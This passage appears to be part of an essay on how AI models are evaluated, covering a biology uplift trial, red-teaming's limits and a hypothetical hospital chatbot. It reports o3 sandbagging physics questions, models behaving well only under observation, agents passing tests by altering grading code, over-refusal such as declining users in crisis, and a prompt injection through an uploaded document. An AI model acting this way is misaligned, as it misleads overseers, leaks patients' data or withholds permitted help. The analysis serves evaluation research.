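Measuring uplift directly requires putting people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet, with language models blocked, including the AI summaries in search results.

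Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well the public versions would have refused.

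The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6 per cent, that interval is compatible with a rate with models from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent.

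The trial therefore showed much less than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. The work was far harder than anyone expected, and so few people finished that a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

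Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval, which under their analysis has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction of about a quarter in a novice's chance of success and more than a doubling of it.

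Other results also point to a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Their group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

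These results provide little evidence about later models. The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, days or weeks before it ended, and the results followed six months after that. A model that gets DNA sequences right would remove one of the main obstacles the participants met. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, because people will get better at using models and an attacker might have specialised biology tools or automated equipment. However, they supplied a working laboratory and split the project into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to find the equipment and join the steps together.

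The trial also shows a difference between the two baselines that I think matters because it determines who benefits from a weak study.

Under the 2022 principle, the vendor has to show that its system is good enough, so a small, inconclusive trial counts against deployment. In an uplift trial, a small sample makes the reassuring result, "no significant difference", more likely. A developer who relies on such a trial should have to show that even uplift at the top of the interval is tolerable. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much uplift is meaningful, so it is unclear whether a factor of 2.62 would be tolerable.

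The comparison group will also change. Hong and colleagues sensibly blocked AI summaries to measure the total effect of language models. If evaluators instead count last year's chatbot as a conventional tool, each new model may add little to the one before, even as the total effect keeps growing.

Capable models can also fail to help people in ordinary work. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Contrary to expectations, software developers in the trial took longer over their tasks when they used AI agents.

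### When a model can recognise a test

Even a test that closely mirrors deployment can give misleading results if the system can distinguish the test from deployment. Epic's sepsis model could not, but evaluators cannot assume the same of frontier models.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from work that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published with OpenAI in September 2025. OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore get some wrong on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In another example from the Apollo work, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. A grader who saw only the final answer could not have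 known that o3 had considered underperforming.

Two examples are too few to show how common this is, and developers don't seem to know. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company has built scenarios from real internal transcripts to make its tests more realistic, but it admits its methods for measuring models' awareness of being tested are imperfect.

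The likely errors make releasing a model look safer than it is. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, looks less capable than it is, and one that behaves well only under observation looks more trustworthy than it is. More realistic tests should help, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

### Long conversations and long tasks

The length of the test creates a second gap between testing and use. On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published a critique of safety evaluations, including the common practice of sending a model one request and checking whether it refuses. People seeking harmful help often work towards it gradually. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find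 a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target.

Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, so each conversation can develop differently. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. Such a conversation is closer to real use than a fixed list of questions, but the result depends on how well the second model imitates a person.

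Anthropic also objects to counting refusals as successes. A model that refused every question about suicide would get an excellent score, but the company, quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, says that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". Automatic graders make the problem worse when they pass a reply because it contains a warning, even though it also contains the dangerous information. Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its products, but its criticisms are more believable because they also apply to its own tests.

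A pass-or-fail score can also hide how serious an AI agent's failure was. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that both score zero, one because of a minor typing error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of the project. Agents can pass improperly too, for instance by finding the answer online or changing the code that marks their work.

Final scores can also make an agent look worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues examined an airline customer-service test using a strict reliability measure, which credits an agent with a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts. Faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused the test to understate performance on this measure by nearly 50 per cent. Even with a corrected score, the agents were not ready to serve passengers, because the logs also contained mistakes serious enough to cause trouble in deployment.

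Kirgis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine the log, meaning the agent's instructions, each step it took and how the grader judged the outcome. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that made up a phone number, which nobody noticed until a later review. But logs can run to millions of words. Evaluators investigating OpenAI's July 2026 incident at Hugging Face used other AI agents to search for harmful actions, and Chen and colleagues note that the evaluators acknowledged the limits and biases of that method.

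### Red-teaming as a substitute for assessment

Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on the Blueprint at OSTP, co-wrote a brief on the limits of red-teaming for the research institute Data & Society. It came out in October 2023, the same month Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which promoted the method. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) argues that red-teaming works when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw, such as revealing a hidden credit card number, but works badly for questions such as whether a system is fair. Friedler and her colleagues also want outsiders to have access, and developers to commit money and staff to fixing what testers find.

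Their criticism also applies to the DEF CON exercise. The organisers had fixed all 21 challenges in advance, so participants could not look for dangers that nobody had thought of. Some of them doubted that the exercise was red-teaming at all.

Three months later, a survey by Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, suggested that researchers were often using red-teaming where Friedler and colleagues thought it weakest. Of the 104 papers surveyed, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that hardly anyone would accept, such as leaking private data. A company can settle a dispute for its own testers by writing a rule, but people who disagree about what counts as hate speech will also disagree about the rule.

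Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as an answer to every worry about a model verges on "security theater". In the six exercises they examined, testers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to attack whatever was easiest to break, leaving harder risks untested. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suspect this is because a company's own testers may have an interest in the release, while outsiders usually have no power to stop it.

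The lack of any blocked release is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies have little reason to publicise tests of a model they abandon. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that testing can stop a release, whether or not red-teaming stopped this one. The complaint that red-teaming is too narrow has held up better. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found the practice concentrated on technical weaknesses in models, with too little attention to the wider systems around them.

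### Can a search for flaws show that a system is safe?

The basic objection to red-teaming is that a list of flaws, even an empty one, does not establish safety. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* calls red-teaming results a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. The objection is correct, but some version of it applies to every test. Even the Michigan researchers' test of the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays could not have ruled out a rare fault.

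What the Michigan study had, and a red team usually lacks, is a meaningful denominator. Suppose testers take a random sample of *n* real conversations and find no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives an approximate upper limit for *p*:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the testers could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. A service with a million conversations a day could still have almost 1,000 failures a day, but its operator would have an estimate of the upper limit.

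Red-teamers cannot use this formula, because they deliberately choose unusual requests. If 3,000 attacks fail, the result mostly reflects the attackers' skill and imagination. The result would be more informative if the developer published who the attackers were, how long they had, what access they got and which risks they did not test. Two of the exercises in Feffer and colleagues' survey ran for six or seven months before release, and a clean result after that much work would deserve more confidence than one after 50 minutes.

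The objection is hard to answer on effectiveness. A chatbot that refuses every request will never give anyone a recipe for a weapon, but it is useless. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which safety measures made models refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke. A red team looking for harmful answers would miss this problem unless someone had told it to count unnecessary refusals too.

So the criticism shows that red-teaming cannot certify a system as safe, but it gives developers no reason to do less of it. In every case that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Friedler and colleagues recommend combining it with outside audits, impact assessments and public consultation.

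### Why capability tests have to come first

Defenders of frontier testing can also point out that a general-purpose model has no single use for testers to reproduce before release. More importantly, nobody can run a field trial of catastrophic misuse. A hospital can run a sepsis alert silently for a month and count its mistakes, but a developer can't release a model to find out whether someone will use it to start an epidemic.

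Monitoring is no substitute either. Epic's customers could still correct or replace a poor sepsis model after three years, though that was late. But if the first sign of a model's danger is a successful attack, monitoring detects it too late to protect the victims. Evaluators therefore have to use stand-ins, such as the safe virus in Hong and colleagues' trial or a simulated company network. Anthropic, which tested OpenAI's models in simulated high-stakes situations in 2025, argued that such tests are likely to catch behaviour that seldom appears in ordinary testing with real users.

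This justifies running capability tests before release, but not running only those tests. Developers may not know every use of their models, but they know that people use them to ask about their health, write code and screen job applicants, and they could test those uses for errors and bias. The organisation that uses the model must then test it again before its own deployment.

### One hospital chatbot, tested twice

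Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot, built on a frontier model, for patients who have just gone home after surgery. It answers their questions, reads their records and books appointments. The model's developer has already checked that the safeguarded version gives little help with weapons and resists most attempts to get past its refusals.

The hospital learns almost nothing from the developer's tests about how well the chatbot gives medical advice. The chatbot might overlook one line in a patient's record and recommend a common painkiller that is risky with the patient's blood thinner. It might misunderstand patients who write in a second language. If a patient writes that she can't face another week like this one, a model that does well on refusal tests might decline to discuss it.

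The hospital can look for these faults, but not by replaying old records, as the Michigan team did with the sepsis model. Those records stayed the same whatever score the software produced. A chatbot's reply affects what the patient writes next, so old messages are useful mainly for testing its first answer. To test later answers, the hospital could have staff play patients, or let the chatbot draft replies that nurses check before sending. The second method brings back OSTP's human baseline, because nurses already answer such questions and reviewers can compare their answers with the chatbot's without knowing which is which.

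If the nurses found no dangerous advice in 600 representative conversations, the rule above would put the failure rate below about one in 200. A hospital with 1,000 such conversations a week could still see nearly five dangerous answers a week. It would have to decide whether its nurses do better, and it may never have measured their failure rate. If the chatbot also acts as an agent, checking only its answers would miss faults in its actions, such as cancelling somebody else's appointment to book the right one.

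The hospital's checks would not cover dangerous help with pathogens, because the nurses have no reason to ask for it and few hospitals employ anyone who could judge the answers. But if the developer had relaxed some filters so that the hospital's chatbot could discuss infections and overdoses, a person posing as a patient might get answers from it that the developer's public product would refuse to give.

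Some faults arise only when the model is combined with the hospital's system. A patient might upload a document with hidden instructions that make the chatbot reveal another patient's record. The developer never had the hospital's records, and the nurses who played patients probably didn't try such an attack. A red team attacking the finished product could find this fault. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, recommends that approach and describes imitating real attacks on whole systems instead of relying on safety benchmarks for the model alone.

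Six months later, the developer may replace the model with a newer version. The developer will presumably repeat its capability tests, but the hospital's 600 conversations were with the old version. The hospital needs to test the chatbot again before patients use the new one, so its contract should require the developer to give advance notice of the change.
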